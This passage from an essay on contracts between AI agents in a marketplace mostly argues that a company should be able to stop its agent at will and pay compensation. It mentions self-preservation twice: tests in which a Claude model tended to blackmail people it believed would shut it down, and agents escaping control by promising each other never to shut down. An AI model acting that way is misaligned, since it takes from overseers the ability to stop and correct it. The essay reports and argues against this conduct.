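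Enforcement can also cause violations. If monitoring software wrongly flags S as fraudulent on Thursday and freezes its account until Saturday, S will miss the deadline. The terms should excuse this delay, and the marketplace should pay for it.

### Changing the rules

After the dispute, the marketplace may want to expand its definition of "ready to publish" to include local units of measurement. S had an arguable defence under the old terms, so the new definition should apply only to later orders. Chaffer and colleagues adopt other scholars' list of six properties of a legal order. The rules should be public, stable and impersonal, people should be able to predict how they apply to new cases, and there should be ways to resolve ambiguities and to revise the rules. Revision conflicts with stability. If the marketplace changed its definitions every night in response to the day's disputes,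 S could never be sure what it was agreeing to.

Ruan objects to agents that plan a task, carry it out and evaluate the result themselves. In his design, the agents that detect a violation report it, and a separate institution updates the rules for everyone. This would stop S from defining "ready to publish" and then certifying its own work. But separating these roles doesn't help much if one company runs all of them, or if they share a model and its blind spots. The design is also very large, with more than sixty kinds of governing institution, and Ruan illustrates it with a worked example of international payments rather than a test.

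If agents could vote on the rules, someone would have to decide who counts as a voter. Chaffer and colleagues suggest that agents might vote on whether an outcome fits their own ethical and legal constraints. A supplier that runs a thousand copies of S would then have a thousand votes. Tomašev and colleagues discuss credentials that prove a unique human is behind an account, as a way to share out resources fairly. A marketplace could also use these credentials to give each person one vote, however many agents that person runs.

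ARIA's approach needs less of this machinery, because S and B would negotiate a protocol for each deal and cryptography would enforce it. This suits conditions that a computer can verify, such as whether a lender has deleted a customer's financial history. It helps little when the two sides disagree about what they meant by a phrase like "ready to publish". ARIA funded an early project by Marro, in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, on whether agents can design, negotiate and follow such protocols themselves. The programme has nearly £50 million in funding, and ARIA plans a larger test, an "Arena" in Britain where agents will run organisations in a small economy, operate machines and sell real products. ARIA expects to open it in early 2027, and it will reveal more about institutions if some of the contracts go wrong.

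### When the principal orders S to stop

Suppose B has a valid claim to the descriptions, and on Wednesday the translation company orders S to stop work. The company might have found a better-paying customer, or S might have started inventing features that the products don't have.

There is a strong case for letting the company stop S whenever it likes, as long as it pays compensation. If S is malfunctioning, the company has to act before a judge could hear the matter. If the company is wrong to stop S, money can usually repair the damage. An agent that weighed each stop order against its promises would sometimes judge wrongly, and the faulty agents would be the ones that most need stopping. Two agents could even escape control by promising each other never to shut down. Hadfield and Koh mention tests in which a Claude model tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down,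 and it would be unwise to give such a model a justification for resisting.

Human contracts often work this way too. Courts in common-law countries usually order a party that breaks a contract to pay damages rather than perform it. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that you will pay damages if you don't keep it.

The argument against this is that B would never really have had a right to the descriptions, only to either descriptions or money, whichever the company preferred. On Raz's view, a promise is supposed to rule out the better-paying job, but here the company may compare the two and choose. Some losses are also hard to make up for with money, as when a hospital needs translated dosage instructions by Friday and instead gets a payment the following month.

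How strongly the commitment binds the company depends on how much compensation it owes for breaking it. Suppose again that the descriptions are worth $300 to the retailer, and that another customer offers the company $300 for the same hours. By switching before S has started, the company raises its profit from $80 to $180. If it only has to refund the $200, it will switch. If it must also pay the $100 the retailer would have gained, it gains nothing by switching. If the new customer offers $400, the company can pay that $100 and still make $180, and the retailer is no worse off. With full compensation, the company stops S only when it gains at least as much from switching as the retailer loses. But only the retailer knows what the descriptions are worth to it, and it may not think $100 is worth pursuing.

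The marketplace can avoid both problems by finding a replacement. If T will do the job at short notice for $260, the marketplace can hire T and take the extra $60 from a deposit the company has made. The retailer gets its descriptions, and nobody has to prove what they were worth. The hospital could insist on a standby supplier before it signs. In both cases the company can switch S off immediately, because doing so doesn't release the company from its debt.

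Who decides what the company owes also matters. *AgentCity* (2026), which divides power among agents much as Ruan does, records a human principal for every agent so that someone is liable, and leaves the authority to judge with human principals. The company's manager should be able to stop S, but someone else should decide whether stopping it was a violation.

The drawback for B is that it can't count on S to resist its own company. ARIA wants agents to be able to give this kind of assurance by verifiably changing their goals or giving up some of their possible actions. That is reasonable for a single simple step, such as releasing $200 from escrow, but dangerous for a week of translation, because an S that nobody could interrupt would keep inventing product features until it had finished all 1,000 descriptions. A safer arrangement leaves the company in control of S and puts only the deposit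 out of its reach.

The company can have the power to stop S without having the power to make S do whatever it orders. Suppose the company orders S to sell the retailer's unpublished texts to a competitor. Compensation can't make the texts secret again, and S can keep the company's commitment by not sending them. An agent that refuses such an order is no harder to switch off. The two powers are harder to separate when stopping does the damage, for instance if S is halfway through replacing the descriptions on the retailer's live website. S should then warn the company and ask for ten minutes to restore the old pages. If the company still says stop, S should stop, and the company should pay for the damage.
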